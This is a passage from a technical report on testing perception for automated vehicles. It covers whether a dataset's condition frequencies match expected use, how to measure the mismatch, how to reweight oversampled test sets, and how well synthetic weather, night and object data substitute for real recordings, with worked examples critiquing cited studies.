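Industry has not settled on a threshold either. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues asked practitioners at a large car company about their main difficulties in testing automated driving. Six of the 12 difficulties they named concerned completeness, including which coverage measures to use and what score would count as "enough testing". The researchers then searched for work on how to argue that testing of end-to-end systems is complete, and only one of the 159 papers they found met their criteria.

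## Measuring whether the data match the frequencies expected in use

Combinatorial coverage records whether a condition occurs in the data, but not whether it occurs as often as it will in use. The proportions matter because a test score is an average over the test set. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, and 86% if those numbers are swapped. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of cats to dogs at about four to three, the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time.

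To check whether a dataset is representative, a developer needs a target distribution, which lists the frequencies expected in use, and a way to measure how much the data differ from it.

### Choosing the target distribution

Stefani and colleagues recommend taking the target from real-world data if representative data exist. If not, the developer turns to simulations, then to a physical argument about how the parameter behaves, and finally to expert judgement or an industry standard. If none of these is available, the developer marks the target as undefined and investigates further. The developer also records each target's source and the reasons for choosing it.

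Real-world data are the best source for the expected frequencies if they come from the same kind of service. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) based their target in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* on real driving and kept their training, validation and test sets close to it. About 84% of their data came from daytime, 7% from twilight and 9% from night. Roads were dry in 70% of the data, wet in 25% and covered in snow or ice in 5%. A robotaxi company that earns most of its money on Friday and Saturday evenings would need a much larger share of night driving.

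Many recordings lack the labels needed to calculate what share of the data each condition makes up. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, found that driving datasets rarely specify the exact weather. They suggest filling in missing labels from Open-Meteo, a weather service, and OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Open-Meteo derives past weather from meteorological models, which may not match the conditions at the car, and the map may be out of date. A weather archive also gives the share of hours with rain, which differs from the share of driving in rain if the cars drive mainly at certain times of day.

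The other sources are weaker. Conditions in a simulation occur as often as someone programmed them to, so the developer still has to justify those frequencies. Experts can estimate how common rain and darkness are, but rarely how common every combination of conditions is. Wiesbrock, whose worked example is an automatic train, asks them only how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, such as there being fewer pedestrians on rainy days. Software then calculates the probability of each combination.

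The choice of target carries much of the safety argument, as Pai's definition of a model's failure probability shows:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model $f$ gets the input $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $P(x)$ is the probability of meeting that input in use. Changing $P$ changes the failure probability for the same model. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples would be enough to measure the miss rate of a runway-sign detector to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. That guarantee holds only if the samples come from the right distribution. Collecting more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for a wrong distribution.

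### Two measures of mismatch

Let $P$ be the target distribution and $Q$ the distribution in the dataset, with shares $P_i$ and $Q_i$ for each condition $i$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from target to data is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

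The distance and the divergence are both zero if the distributions are identical. The distance can't exceed 1, but the divergence has no upper limit. Suppose a developer expects 70% clear weather, 20% rain and 10% fog, and the dataset has 85%, 13% and 2%.

| Weather | Target | Dataset | Term in the divergence | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.136 | 0.15 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.086 | 0.07 |
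| Fog | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.161 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.111 | 0.30 |

The divergence is about 0.11 and the total variation distance is 0.15. The divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and would be only 0.08 with the data first. Putting the target first gives more weight to conditions that are common in use but scarce in the data, which are the ones a safety engineer worries about.

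On the scale that Stefani and colleagues propose, a divergence below 0.05 is "excellent". The upper limits for "good", "moderate" and "poor" are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50, and anything higher is a "fail". The weather dataset therefore counts as "good", although it contains only a fifth of the expected fog. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather, 3% in rain and 30% in fog. Testing on this dataset would then give a miss rate of 1.8%, but the rate in use would be 4.3%.

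The total variation distance has a more direct meaning. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of conditions. If the images of each kind of weather are typical of that weather, the miss rate in the test can differ from the rate in use by at most 15 percentage points, but this limit is far too loose to help here.

Neither measure handles a missing condition well. If the dataset had no fog and 87% clear weather, the total variation distance would rise only from 0.15 to 0.17. The divergence would become infinite, because the formula divides by zero. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving every empty category a share of one in a million, which makes the divergence about 1.09, a "fail". With a share of one in a thousand, it would be 0.39, or "poor". They therefore require data in every category before they consider the divergence.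 A developer should also report the ratio of actual to expected share for each condition, since a single total can obscure a condition that has only a fifth of its expected share.

### Large samples and the chi-squared test

EASA names the chi-squared test among the methods it expects developers to use for comparing data with a target. With $n$ items in total, $O_i$ of them in category $i$, the test statistic is

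$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - nP_i)^2}{nP_i}$$

If the statistic exceeds a critical value, the developer concludes that the data do not follow the target. But for the same shares, the statistic grows in proportion to $n$. Suppose the weather shares in a dataset are 70.1%, 20.0% and 9.9%, almost exactly as expected. With 10,000 images the statistic is 0.11, far below the critical value of 5.99. With 1.97 million images it is 22.5, and the dataset fails the test.

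In Stefani and colleagues' large set of collision-avoidance records, the chi-squared test rejected every parameter, including one whose distribution was almost perfectly flat, as it was expected to be. With that many records, the test nearly always detects some difference, but a developer needs to know how large the difference is.

Cramér's V measures the size by removing the effect of $n$:

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2/n}$$

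For the nearly perfect weather dataset, V is 0.003 regardless of the number of images. For the dataset with too little fog, it is 0.35. Stefani and colleagues rate V below 0.10 as "excellent", with further boundaries at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, so the second dataset is "poor" on V, although it is "good" on the divergence. Their criterion requires both measures to be within a tolerance, for example "good" or better, which this dataset would fail.

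They applied both measures to the inputs of the vertical and horizontal components. The developer can compare these inputs with a target directly because this is not a vision task.

| Component | Parameter | Assumed target | Divergence | Published V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Height difference | Normal | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Vertical | Own vertical rate | Normal | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
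| Vertical | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| Horizontal | Distance to intruder | Uniform | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| Horizontal | Bearing | Uniform | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Horizontal | Relative heading | Uniform | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Horizontal | Intruder's speed | Uniform | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
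| Horizontal | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters pass on both measures, and only those four have data in every bin. Empty bins raise the divergence much more than they raise V, which partly explains why the two measures disagree about height difference, vertical rate and bearing.

The published V values look too small. When two distributions are close, V² is roughly twice the divergence, so the divergence for distance to the intruder implies a V of about 0.22, or "moderate", but the published value is 0.021. The paper's discussion describes a version of V that also divides $\chi^2$ by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of bins minus one. With 100 bins, this makes V about ten times smaller, which would explain the difference. The extra division would also lower V for the weather example from 0.35 to 0.25 and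 change its rating from "poor" to "moderate". Anyone who sets a threshold for V therefore has to specify the formula too.

Several of the results also depend more on the assumed target than on the data. Time to closest approach matches a uniform distribution almost by construction, because the simulator recorded each encounter at regular intervals as that time ran down. For height difference, the researchers assumed a normal distribution spread across ±2,800 feet, but most of the simulated encounters were within ±500 feet. They acknowledge that real encounters are concentrated at small height differences and that the broad target partly explains the "fail", and they recommend replacing the target with a distribution from air-traffic surveillance data.

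Testing one parameter at a time can also miss a missing combination of conditions. Suppose that 20% of a shuttle's driving is at night and 25% is in rain, and that the two are independent, so 5% is on rainy nights. A dataset with 20% night and 25% rain, but no rain at night, matches both parameters exactly. If the developer compares the four combinations of light and weather instead, the total variation distance is 0.10.

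### Estimating the distance when the true frequencies are uncertain

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, compare full combinations and treat the target as uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how often each combination occurs on the road. They start with an analyst's estimate and update it with observations. The updated estimate for the share of combination $k$ is

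$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{n_0\,y_k + m_k}{n_0 + n}$$

where $y_k$ is the analyst's initial estimate, $m_k$ is the number of times the combination occurred in $n$ observed scenes, and $n_0$ is the weight of the initial estimate, expressed as a number of observations. Since the right weight is debatable, they use a range, such as 5 to 20. Suppose the analyst expects rainy city nights to make up 4% of driving, but they occur only once in 100 observed scenes. The updated estimate is 1.1% with a weight of 5 and 1.5% with a weight of 20. Calculating the total variation distance at both ends of the range gives an interval instead of a single number.

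Their example has five factors with two values each: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speed up to or above 50 km/h. These form 32 combinations. The researchers generated a test suite of 1,600 scenarios and oversampled difficult conditions, for example by multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4 and that of night by 1.25. The resulting distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045, so they conclude that the suite is highly representative.

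That result looks too good for a suite that deliberately oversamples dangerous situations. The weights alone put the suite about 0.11 away from the road frequencies that the paper assumes. The example probably uses the suite's own counts as the observations from the road, so the estimated road frequencies are almost the same as the suite's, apart from a small pull towards the initial estimate. This would also explain why the distance roughly doubles each time $n_0$ doubles, from 0.0011 to 0.0023 and then 0.0045. The researchers acknowledge that both distributions often come from the same limited data and leave the problem to future work. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is not evidence that an oversampled suite can be representative.

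The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. One occurrence in 100 scenes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The example's interval reflects only the choice of $n_0$, because it uses the average estimate at each end of the range. The underlying statistical model also describes the sampling error, so a developer could use it to calculate a wider interval that includes that error.

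### Matching frequencies while oversampling dangerous conditions

Developers have good reasons to oversample difficult conditions. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) cites figures that 50% of road deaths occur at night and 14% in rain. If a developer matched the night share in Naumann and colleagues' data, only 9% of the images would show night, when half of these deaths occur. The problem is worse for rarer conditions. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes roughly 300 pedestrians, even if the detector misses none of them. If a condition makes up 0.1% of driving, a matched test set would need about 300,000 pedestrians to include that many in the condition.

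Developers usually handle this by separating the training data from the test data. The training set can have whatever mix produces the best detector, because the developer doesn't use it to estimate the error rate. *ZYT-World* (2026), a generative driving simulator, kept the rare conditions in its fleet recordings and discarded some of the common ones. Rain, fog and snow still made up only about 6.3% of the resulting dataset, because discarding sunny clips doesn't add new recordings of bad weather. *ZYT-World* also removed about 2% of the clips because dirt on the lens or heavy precipitation had severely degraded them. That may suit a simulator, but in a detector's dataset the same filter could remove weather that the ODD permits.

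Wiesbrock argues that training data must also be representative, because an unbalanced set produces systematic errors. Training a detector on equal amounts of fog and clear weather, rather than on the mix expected in use, might make it worse in clear weather, where the car spends most of its time. The developer can check this for a given detector by training it on both mixes and comparing the results in each condition. EASA's requirement for representative data also applies to training sets, so a developer who skews one on purpose should document the intended share of each condition and the reason for it.

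Test sets can be skewed too, if the developer corrects the result. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) describes a test set with 250 images each of rain, fog, night and snow. Equal shares are useful for comparing the four conditions, but the overall average is not an error rate for any real city. To estimate one, the developer multiplies the miss rate $\hat p_c$ in each condition by that condition's expected share:

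$$\hat p = \sum_c P(c)\,\hat p_c$$

The table applies this to three test sets of 3,000 pedestrians, with the weather shares and miss rates from the earlier example. The margins assume that misses are independent.

| Test set | Clear, rain, fog | Raw miss rate | Reweighted | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little fog | 2,550, 390, 60 | 1.8% | 4.3% | ±1.2 |
| Matched to use | 2,100, 600, 300 | 4.3% | 4.3% | ±0.7 |
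| Equal shares | 1,000 each | 11.3% | 4.3% | ±0.6 |

Reweighting corrects the average in all three cases, but it cannot make up for the missing fog images. In the first set, each pedestrian in fog counts five times, so a few chance misses change the result a lot. The equal set gives the most precise estimate because it has more data where the detector fails most often. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives a statistical bound on the failure rate that tightens when the extra samples fall where failures occur and loosens as the largest permitted weight grows. Wiesbrock warns that developers must recalculate the significance of their results after reweighting.

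The method also assumes that the images within each condition are typical of it. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice. If all 1,000 pedestrians in the fog data were recorded on one misty morning in a park, weighting cannot make them represent pedestrians in fog on a main road.

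For test drives on public roads, the correction is much harder. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the distance a developer must drive to validate a driver-assistance system. One is to choose routes where failures are more likely and then reweight the results. The review found no published work that had done this for road tests. A route has so many relevant properties that its probability is hard to model, and estimating that probability requires road data, which offsets some of the reduction in driving. The developer may also mistake a correlation for a cause. If false braking is common on a route with many bridges, but low sun causes it, driving under more bridges at noon will reveal little.

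Even when the average failure rate is correct, a system may fail too often for one group. Wiesbrock describes a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 10⁸ cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin twice in 10⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 10⁸, so the system appears to meet the requirement even though it misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately, with the other conditions in the proportions expected for that group. A robotaxi developer can do the same for fog or rainy nights, and oversampling those conditions in the test set makes this practical.

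## Producing synthetic data for missing conditions

Oversampling a dangerous condition requires recordings of it, and the robotaxi's trace table listed none from rainy nights. The developer could fill this gap with synthetic data, meaning sensor data that a renderer, simulator or generative model has made or altered. Results so far are mixed: in tests on real recordings, training with synthetic snow quadrupled a lidar detector's score for cars, but training with synthetic fog lowered a camera detector's score until the researchers changed the training settings.

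### From a named gap to a retrained detector

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kassel propose a loop that finds gaps in a dataset by testing and then fills them with generated images (*A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, 2025). They report no measured results, so the paper doesn't show whether the loop works.

The loop starts from a requirement for each combination of ODD conditions $o$:

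$$P(s \ge \tau \mid o) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, $\tau$ is the score it must reach, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance that $s$ falls below $\tau$. The developer generates test images for many combinations and looks for those where the detector fails the requirement. To limit the number of tests, they check larger combinations only where these are critical to safety.

A requirement can fail because there are too few test images to judge the detector, or because the detector is clearly not good enough. The robotaxi's 40 pedestrians on rainy nights were too few, so its developer needs more test images. A detector that misses 12 out of 100 pedestrians needs better training. More training data will not help if the camera barely registers a person in black clothing, because the information is missing from the image, so the developer needs a better sensor or a narrower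 ODD.

Moustafa and colleagues then locate the gap by splitting the distribution of images $x$, object classes $y$ and conditions $o$ into three factors:

$$p(x,y,o) = p(o)\,p(y\mid o)\,p(x\mid y,o)$$

The dataset may have no rainy nights, rainy nights without cyclists, or rainy-night cyclists who all wear the same yellow cape. Developers can fill these gaps by changing the weather, adding objects or varying the objects' appearance, respectively.

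They also argue that small errors in rare conditions can significantly raise the overall risk. But their formula for total risk weights each condition by its frequency, so a rare condition usually adds little to the total. Rare conditions therefore need their own requirements.

For the robotaxi, filling the gap would take six steps:

1. Name the gap: pedestrians at night, in rain below 2.5 mm/h, under working street lamps.
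2. Specify the scenes: distances, clothing, lamp spacing, wetness of the road, and the camera's position and exposure.
3. Generate the images with their labels, and check a sample by hand.
4. Mix them with the real training images.
5. Retrain the detector, and train a second copy for equally long on real images alone.
6. Test both on real rainy-night images that played no part in training or in the choice of settings.

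The specification is easy to get wrong because few generators use the ODD's units. For *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, researchers at Bosch set "precipitation" in the CARLA driving simulator to values between 60 and 100, which are not in millimetres per hour. They prompted another generator for "heavy rain". The robotaxi's ODD excludes heavy rain, so images made this way could fail to cover the conditions missing from its data.

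### Rendering a modelled scene

A game engine can render any scene for which someone has built 3D models. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, Lin and Wu, 2026) uses Unreal Engine to build village streets with electric tricycles, small low-speed cars and market stalls, which are rare in the best-known driving datasets.

The engine also produces the labels. With each picture it outputs a map that gives every class its own colour, and a script draws a box around each connected patch of colour. The outlines are exact, but the method can miscount objects. Two overlapping tricycles form one patch and get one box, while a pole in front of a car can split the car into two patches, which get two boxes. Giving every object its own colour and drawing one box per colour would prevent both errors.

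Rendering suits rare objects and arrangements that would be dangerous to stage, such as an overturned lorry. *SynthDrive* (2025), a simulation pipeline, produced 40,026 synthetic A-frame signs and 19,544 synthetic warning tripods. The synthetic data amounted to about 20% of the real training data, and average precision on the rare classes rose by 3.5%.

The main weakness of rendered images is that their textures, light and shadows differ from those in camera images, so a detector may learn features that real objects lack. A simulator may also be unable to produce the missing condition. CARLA, for example, had no snow when the Bosch team used it.

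An engine can simulate several sensors at once. *FogDrive* (2026) contains camera, lidar and radar data for about 660 scenes, each in clear air and at three fog levels, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. All four versions of a scene share the same labels, which makes them easy to compare but leaves bounding boxes around objects that the fog has hidden.

### Altering real recordings

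Altering a recording keeps the real street, traffic and camera, and changes only the missing condition. Fog is the easiest case because it follows a simple optical law. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, calculate each foggy pixel $I$ from the clear pixel $J$, the colour of the fog $A$ and the distance $d$:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}, \qquad \beta \approx \frac{3}{V}$$

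The visibility $V$ is in metres, so the developer can copy it from the ODD. A neural network estimates the distances from the image, and its errors make the fog too thin or too thick in places.

The labels are the boxes that people drew on the clear image. With a visibility of 50 metres, 5% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera, but only 0.25% from one at 100 metres. A box around the farther object is almost entirely grey, and training on it teaches the detector to report objects that are not visible in the image. Mohamed and Huang kept every box unchanged in fog as thick as this. A developer could use the formula to remove boxes where $t$ is too small.

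A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fog multiplies the returning signal by $e^{-2\beta d}$. At 50 metres in the same fog, only 0.25% remains. Droplets also reflect some of the pulse, which creates phantom points close to the sensor. Fog simulators calculate the returns from the object and the droplets and keep the stronger one, so a point on a car may dim or move to a position in mid-air.

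Snow and rain both remove real points from a lidar scan and add false ones. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) simulates these changes with a physical model, then uses a neural network to predict the brightness of the remaining points. The original 3D boxes still apply unless the simulated snow has removed every point inside one. Counting the points in each box would reveal those cases.

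Night is harder to simulate with a formula, because darkening a daytime picture doesn't add the light from street lamps or the glare of headlights on wet asphalt.

Developers can also insert an object into a real recording. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) place a 3D model in real video, then use a generative model to redraw the scene with suitable shadows and reflections. They label the object with the box they used to position it. If the new object hides a pedestrian, however, the pedestrian's label may remain. Objects inserted close to the camera improved a detector less than distant ones, probably because they blocked the view of other objects.

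The same approach works for radar. *4D-RaDiff* (2025) generates radar points for single objects and inserts them, with their bounding boxes, into real recordings. Inserting only generated objects gave a slightly lower detection score than inserting objects copied from other real recordings, and using both gave the best score.

### Generative models and driving world models

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text description and often by a layout of the scene. A driving world model simulates how a scene develops over time, for example in response to the vehicle's path. *HelloWorld* (2026), a two-billion-parameter world model, generates video for chosen trajectories and scene conditions and can also produce lidar data. *Beyond the Camera* (2026) extends scene forecasting to thermal images in adverse weather.

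These models suit changes in light and weather that affect the whole scene. In *FrozenDrive*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a diffusion model the map, 3D boxes and distances from a daytime recording, and a text prompt for night or rain. The model then redraws the scene for all the vehicle's cameras.

The boxes that guide the model also serve as the image's labels, so the labels will be wrong or incomplete where the model leaves out an object, distorts it or adds another, as it may do. To measure this, Jeong and colleagues ran a detector trained on real images on generated copies of real scenes. Average precision for bicycles fell from 36.1 on the real images to 9.2 on the generated ones, and for construction vehicles it fell from 11.4 to 0.7. This kind of generative model is therefore a poor choice when the missing condition is a rare object.

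The Bosch team handled the problem by blending each diffusion image with the simulator image it came from. They gave the diffusion image a weight of 0.9 for buildings and vegetation, 0.3 for pedestrians and 0.1 for cars. A developer could also discard images in which an existing detector cannot find the labelled objects, but this would remove the difficult examples the dataset needs.

Generated radar data is less useful for bad weather so far. *RadarGen* (2025) produces radar points from camera images and struggles in dark scenes, where the models it relies on fail to recognise vehicles. *L2RDaS* (2025) converts lidar data into radar data, but its training recordings all came from clear weather. However, fog is less of a problem for radar, and in *FogDrive*, adding radar improved detection at every fog density.

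### Four gaps tested on real data

The table gives average precision, from 0 to 100, for four experiments. Each score is a mean over several object classes, except in the snow experiment, which scored only cars. The tests differ in difficulty, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Gap | Study | Synthetic training data | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, cameras | Jeong and colleagues | Normal scenes redrawn as night | 6.6 | 18.2 |
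| Snow, lidar | Anand and colleagues | 4,000 clear scans turned into snow | 6.8 | 28.4 |
| Fog, camera | Mohamed and Huang | 270,000 images with fog, followed by training on real fog | 25.5 | 24.5 to 24.9 |
| Rural objects, camera | Zhu and colleagues | 2,100 rendered images added to 4,200 real ones | 73.3 and 73.6 (two detectors) | 75.8 and 69.2 |

The night experiment used nuScenes, a public dataset with six cameras per vehicle. The baseline model had trained only on scenes in normal weather and light. Generated night scenes raised its score to 18, while hand-made filters that darken images raised it only to 7.4, so the quality of the generated scenes made a large difference. In rain, the score rose from 31.6 to 35.2 with generated scenes and fell to 30.8 with filters. The night score of 18 is still very low, and the comparison does not include a model trained on real night scenes, so it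 doesn't show how much of the gap remains.

For snow, Anand and colleagues tested on real Canadian recordings. Adding simulated snow to training scans of German streets raised the score from 6.8 to 28.4. The streets were the same in both sets, so the snow must account for the improvement. Training on 4,000 real snow scans gave 47.9, but those scans came from the same dataset as the test scans, so they also matched them in local traffic and equipment. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) focuses on separating the effect of weather on lidar detection from the effects of such differences between datasets.

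A detector trained on 2,000 synthetic and 2,000 real snow scans scored 39.5, compared with 32.6 when the synthetic half was clear weather instead. The researchers call the first mixture complementary, but they did not train a detector on the real snow scans alone, so it is unclear whether adding synthetic snow improved the score.

The fog experiment is the clearest failure. Mohamed and Huang added fog to 270,000 images from Waymo's public dataset, then tested on real fog. Without any training on real fog, a detector trained only on clear weather scored 6.5, and the detectors trained on synthetic fog scored 6.3 and 5.9. Further training on real fog raised all the scores, but the detectors first trained on synthetic fog still scored lower than the detector trained on real fog without synthetic fog.

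A learning rate ten times higher (a larger adjustment at each training step) reversed this, with scores of 25.7 and 26.1. The paper's headline gain of 1.17 points came from an older set of synthetic fog images, which reached 26.7. These gains are fragile because the real fog dataset had only 1,140 images, about 15% of them for testing, and the researchers compared learning rates on the test images. They also compared every rate with a single real-only score, so part of the gain may come from the tuning. Viewers had preferred the new fog to the older fog in 93% of comparisons, which shows that how realistic images look to people is a poor guide to how useful they are for training.

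Zhu and colleagues trained 13 detectors to find the rural objects and tested them on 517 real images. With one synthetic image for every two real ones, five detectors improved, one stayed the same and seven got worse. They still conclude that this ratio improves detection, and their best detector did gain 2.5 points. With equal numbers of synthetic and real images, 12 of the 13 got worse. They trained the real-only detectors on a different computer from the others, in some cases with different batch sizes, which may explain part of the change. They give scores per class only for the mixed dataset, so the results do not show whether the detectors became better at finding stalls or tricycles.

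Zeng and colleagues show why a detector trained with synthetic data should be compared with a real-only detector trained for equally long. Earlier studies had trained on synthetic images and then on real ones, which doubled the training time. A detector trained for that doubled time on only the 28,130 real nuScenes samples scored 38.4, higher than detectors trained with data from five earlier generators, which scored between 35.4 and 38.1. Their own method added 420 samples with inserted objects and reached 38.7. At a higher image resolution, the method raised the score from 36.1 to 40.7 after normal training, but only from 43.1 to 44.5 after three times as much training.

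Simple methods can also match elaborate ones. In the Bosch study, a model that assigns a class to every pixel scored 57.8 on real night images after training on clear weather. Adding data from the full pipeline raised the score to 60.5, and hand-made filters raised it to 60.6. Neither improved the score in fog. In a separate object-detection test, adding images from one diffusion model to the simulator's images lowered the score from 29.9 to 20.6.

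Even real data from the missing condition may not be the most useful. When the Bosch team added real fog images to clear ones, their detector scored 44.6 in fog, but it scored 51.4 when they added real snow images instead. The team does not explain the difference, but it means developers should also try data from related conditions.

### How much synthetic data to mix in

A mixing ratio combines how many synthetic images there are for each real one with how often training uses each kind, and developers can set these separately. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) uses ten synthetic images per real image but gives both kinds equal weight in training. With 512 real and 5,120 synthetic images, training therefore uses each real image ten times as often as each synthetic one. At this fixed weight, adding more synthetic images kept improving the results.

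When Zhu and colleagues doubled the number of rendered images, they also raised those images' share of the training data from a third to a half, so the drop in scores may come from the larger share rather than the larger number. A developer who sees such a drop should try giving the synthetic images less weight before discarding them.

No single ratio of synthetic to real data works for every task. *WeatherGen* (2025) replaced 256 of 3,469 clear lidar scans, or 7.4%, with generated bad-weather scans. In a study of pallet detection, *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), the gain from mixing synthetic and real images was most notable when only a tenth of the real data was available, and synthetic images alone were not good enough. It makes sense to start with a small share of synthetic data, increase it in steps, and choose the share that performs best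 on real validation images separate from the final test set.

The choice of images matters too. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) keeps all the real data and selects a fixed number of synthetic scenes based on how well the resulting model drives in simulation.

### Generating, collecting or excluding

Real data is usually better if the developer can get it. In the snow experiment, 4,000 real scans beat every mixture. In the Bosch study, the best synthetic data gave a detection score of 33.9 in adverse conditions, compared with 39.1 for real data.

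Even with generated training images, developers still have to record real examples of the condition for the final test, such as the roughly 300 rainy-night pedestrians that the robotaxi's developer needs. While a crew is out in the rain, it can also record training data on other streets at little extra cost. The developer could then generate images to add variety, such as cyclists in capes.

Collecting real data becomes impractical if the condition is rare or dangerous. According to *WeatherGen*, building a lidar dataset of about a thousand frames in bad weather takes years. Mohamed and Huang point out that foggy streets also tend to be emptier, so each recording contains fewer people and cars. One compromise is to record real weather but let software produce the labels. *WILD SAM* (2026) does this for lidar in rain and snow, filters out unreliable labels and adds simulated weather.

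Excluding the condition from the ODD needs no new images and is the quickest option if the car can detect the condition. The robotaxi could stay in its depot on rainy nights until the crew has enough recordings. Exclusion won't keep an overturned lorry off the street, so rendering such lorries or inserting them into existing images is a sensible way to get training images. A scrapped lorry on a test track could supply some real images for the test.

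If the developer cannot obtain real test images, the effect of the new training data remains unknown unless synthetic test results can count as evidence.

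## Testing whether synthetic data can stand in for real data

A developer who trains a detector on synthetic images can check whether those images helped by testing the detector on real ones. If the test images are synthetic too, no later step will expose a mistake. Suppose the robotaxi's detector misses 0.5% of generated pedestrians on rainy nights. That figure supports a claim about the car only if the detector would do about as well with real pedestrians in real rain, and the developer has to show this separately.

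Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, mapped 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones. They distinguish false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. A false alarm wastes engineering time, but the developer can discover it by trying to reproduce the failure on a test track. False confidence is harder to discover because hardly any developers investigate a pass. Synthetic tests are therefore easier to justify as a way to find failures than as evidence that a system has few of them.

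### Appearance and content

Synthetic data can differ from real data in appearance, such as texture, lighting and sensor noise, or in content, meaning which objects appear and where. A better renderer won't fix differences in content, so a generated street may look exactly like a photograph and still contain no wheelchair users.

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes lidar detectors trained on digital twins, which are virtual copies of real sites. The twins differed from the test data in content, because they contained no walking pedestrians, and in appearance, because their frames had about 220,000 points against 50,000 in the test frames. Objects in the twins were also smaller and sparser than real ones, their labelled boxes were tighter than the real annotations, and one twin was offset from the real sensor's coordinates. Most of the achievable improvement came from correcting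 the twins. Some of these faults are in the labels and alignment, so a developer should check those before assuming the renderer is at fault.

The methods for checking real data also work for content: count the combinations and compare their frequencies with the target. Appearance needs other tests.

### Comparing distributions and scores

Looking at the images is the simplest test. Cappi and colleagues put a frame from a real landing beside two synthetic versions and noted how similar the runway's surroundings looked. Numerical measures replace the eye. *Cam2Sim* (2026) uses some that compare matching real and generated frames, and others that compare whole sets of images. The best known of the second kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, called features, and the FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the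 real and synthetic features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

Two quite different datasets can have an FID of zero. Suppose one feature is −1 in half the real images and +1 in the other half, while its synthetic values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The means and variances match, so the FID for this feature is zero, but the most common synthetic values, those near 0, never occur in the real images. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) warns more generally that datasets can differ even when their summary statistics match.

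A bad FID is still a reason to distrust a simulator. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) tested perception models on scenes that neural networks had reconstructed from recordings, and found that poor image-quality scores went with a large gap between results on real and simulated images. However, a good FID doesn't show that a detector will respond correctly.

A more direct test is to run the same model on a real set and a synthetic set and compare the scores. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) did this for two driving models on 14 reconstructed sequences. The errors in the models' planned paths were very similar on original and rendered images. However, the comparison only replayed the recorded route. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* reports that image quality falls rapidly when the viewpoint changes, which happens as soon as the car under test brakes or steers differently from the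 recording car.

In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), detectors scored above 76% on a combined detection measure with generated frames of cars, buses and trucks. Such a high score is encouraging but doesn't show whether a detector misses the same vehicles in the generated frames as in the real ones.

### Why the totals can agree by accident

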